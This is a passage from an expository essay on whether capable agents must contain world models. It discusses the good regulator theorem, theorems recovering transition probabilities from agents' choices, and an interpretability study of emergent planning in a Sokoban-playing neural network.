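where S is the set of the system's states and R the set of the regulator's acts. Suppose a regulator sometimes responded to the same state with acts that led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the commoner one would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator wasn't the best. All the acts that a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep any one of them and drop the rest.

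Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." It shows that the simplest of the best regulators respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. If a thermostat had two buttons that both turned on the heater, it could choose between them at random and do equally well without following this rule. Conant and Ashby admit that some of the best regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex.

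The larger weakness is that a mapping from states to acts counts as a model in the theorem. Wooldridge defines a purely reactive agent as such a mapping, so the theorem implies that a purely reactive regulator is good enough if it can sense the whole state, which is nearly the reverse of the slogan. The mapping doesn't predict what the system will do next, and it may even assign the same act to every state.

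A reaction can look like foresight if it is triggered early enough. Conant and Ashby describe a cow whose blood temperature rises, without first falling, when it stands in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold and trigger a response before its blood has cooled.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but it changes what it means to have a model. An observer decides which situations count as good, then finds a set of good situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each inner state of the agent, this set contains certain states of the environment, and the observer can interpret the agent as believing that the environment is in one of them. The paper proves that these beliefs always change consistently with the evidence,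 if the agent is allowed to forget things.

The toy beetle on the four-by-four grid has 64 combinations of square and heading, and it faces the edge in 16 of them. Suppose its latest sensor reading puts it in one of two inner states, "edge" or "clear". An observer can then say that the beetle in state "edge" believes it is in one of those 16 combinations, and in state "clear" that it is in one of the other 48. These beliefs are true, and turning at the edge makes sense given them, but they contain no more information than the sensor reading. On this account a doorstop also has beliefs, although they never change because it has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and emphasise that the observer chooses the interpretation.

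### Choices that reveal probabilities

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard for what counts as a world model. It must estimate, for every state s, action a and possible next state s′, the probability that doing a in s leads to s′. They prove that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, one can work out these probabilities from its choices alone.

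They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Its action may depend on the goal it is given and on everything that has happened so far.

The simplest goals are to reach certain states or perform certain acts, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence, such as a robot's goal to "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", or as alternatives, where achieving either one is enough. A goal's depth is the number of stages in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has a depth of three.

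The proof offers the agent alternatives whose relative merits depend on the unknown probability. Imagine a robot in a building with a sticky door, which shuts by itself and opens on 70% of pushes. The robot has to do one of two things:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

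The robot can't influence the door, so its only real decision is which button to press.

| k | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after green | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

Someone who knew nothing about the door could give the robot this task with k = 0, k = 1 and so on, and see when the robot switches from green to red. It switches at k = 7, which suggests a probability of 7/10. The best possible robot would switch there for any true probability between about 65% and 74%. With a hundred pushes, that range would be only about one percentage point wide.

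The robot doesn't have to be perfect. If its chance of success were always at least half the best possible, it could press the wrong button only when k was 6 or 7, so its first red press would still come at 6, 7 or 8.

Richens and colleagues prove that in general the error is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate. The agent can handle goals up to depth n, and its chance of reaching each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The door task has depth 21, with one stage for the button and two for each push. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.20. With a thousand pushes, or depth 2,001, it is at most about 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must reflect the probabilities accurately if it can handle long enough goals. Its relative error on rare events can still be large, however. For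 instance, it may treat a very unlikely event as impossible.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, obtains the probabilities from simpler goals. Suppose the robot can aim either for the door to open several times in a row or for it to stay shut once. If the door opens on 70% of attempts, the chance of three openings in a row is 0.7³ ≈ 34%, the chance of four is 24%, and the chance of one failure is 30%. The best robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 68% and 72%.

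Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that can't observe the whole state. Oddly, the second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After the right first choice, such an agent can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door often enough, and it may reach the goal without being able to tell. This works because the goals concern what really happens and have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

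### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose a robot has to light a lamp at the next step by pulling one of two levers. It should pull the left lever if the left works 90% of the time and the right 80%, but also if they work 20% and 10% of the time. Its choice shows at most that the other lever is no more reliable. Richens and colleagues conclude that the choices of such an agent place no limits on any single probability.

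The theorem doesn't apply to most of the reactive systems in the earlier sections, either for this reason or because they have only one goal. The toy beetle only has to avoid a fall at each step. Richens and colleagues consider only goals about what happens now, next or eventually, which excludes staying on the table forever, since that must always hold. The one-bit swarm can gather but can't take instructions. Neither system is a counterexample to the theorem, and the theorem is no evidence that either contains a model. Toto, the robot from Brooks's group that came closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, had a map.

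Flexible goal pursuit also means coping with changed circumstances. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model includes what influences what as well as how often one thing follows another. Richens and colleagues combine the two results to argue that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals in familiar ones.

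They also tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 acts. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 600, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But these agents had an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, but it can't show that a model will form in an agent that starts without one.

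### A network that learned to plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban without a built-in model. In this puzzle, the player walks around a walled grid, here eight squares by eight, and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. A player who considers only the next step will therefore often fail.

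The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. These numbers carry over from one move to the next, so the network has memory and its units are not purely reactive in the strict sense, though each unit does only a small, fixed calculation. Training lasted 250 million moves and did not give the network a separate program for predicting the effects of moves or searching through them.

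Bush and colleagues suspected that the network might record two things about each square: the direction, if any, from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player will next push a box off it. They looked for this information with linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal numbers. A probe that used only the network's 32 numbers for one square did far better than one that used the visible contents of that square. Adding the network's numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square concerned.

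When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely. During training, the arrows appeared along with the network's ability to use this extra time to solve more puzzles.

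The arrows might still have played no part in choosing moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long solution, and altered the network's numbers so that they represented the long one. The player had a choice of paths to walk in one set of puzzles and a choice of routes for a box in the other. Each set contained 200 puzzles, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The table shows how often the player solved the puzzle the long way after these alterations and after random ones of similar size.

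| Layer altered | Walking, planned alteration | Walking, random | Box, planned alteration | Box, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the arrows influence the player's moves. The random alterations worked surprisingly often and their results varied widely, so part of the effect may come from merely disturbing the network. But disturbance can hardly explain the difference between 80.6% and 4.1%. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of another design that played Sokoban. They leave open whether learning to plan is common to networks and environments in general.

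*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the same type of network in more detail. It finds that many of the 32 numbers per square directly represent how inclined the player is to move in a particular direction, either soon or later on. One can therefore read much of the plan from individual numbers, without training a probe to combine them.

The theorem covers general agents, which the Sokoban network is not, since its only goal is to solve the current puzzle. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a planning process can form across many simple units without anyone designing it, if the task penalises short-sighted moves and training is long enough.

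### Must the model be a part?

A critic of the theorem can object that a model recovered from an agent's behaviour need not exist as a separate part of the agent. The robot at the sticky door could use a list that pairs every k up to 6 with "green" and every k from 7 onwards with "red". The list doesn't include the fact that the door opens 70% of the time. An observer can work this out from where the list changes from green to red, but the robot has no separate model that it could consult for another purpose. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing acts, encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan.

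The information might not even be inside the agent. Suppose the 70% figure were written on the door, and the robot read it and calculated which button to press. Its choices would reveal the probability just as before, although it had never stored the number. This is compatible with Brooks's idea of using the world as the model.

The best reply to the critic is that the list would be too large. A world with 20 states and 5 acts has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. For the button task with ten pushes, a list needs ten entries for each probability, one for every k from 0 to 9, which makes 20,000. That covers a single family of goals, and Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. No list could include them all, so a system of manageable size has to produce its responses from something the goals have in common. The 2,000 probabilities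 and a method of planning would be enough. This makes a shared model likely in an agent with very many goals, just as Ginsberg's counting argument made large tables of reactions unlikely. However, the model could still be spread across the system in such a way that no part corresponds to it.

Intervening on a system can settle the question in a particular case. In the Sokoban network, Bush and colleagues changed the stored route without changing the board, and the player took the new route. The plan is therefore a part in a useful sense, because one can find it, alter it and predict the result. The list of buttons has no such part, since changing one entry would change only what the robot does for that k.

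Whether the Sokoban network is a case of rationality from non-rational components depends on what counts as a component. If the components are its individual units, the description fits, because no unit plans anything. If they are its three layers, each component already holds a version of the plan, since the probes detected it in every layer, although the probes can't show whether one layer could improve the plan alone. The planning process itself could also count as a component, with the rest of the network supplying it with information and carrying out its decisions. The network's good play would then come from a part that is itself at least modestly rational.

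By contrast, none of the fifteen behaviours in Herbert's arm plans on its own, and no group of them stores a route to the can that an experimenter could find and replace. The only ways to alter Herbert's path would be to change its reactions or move the furniture.
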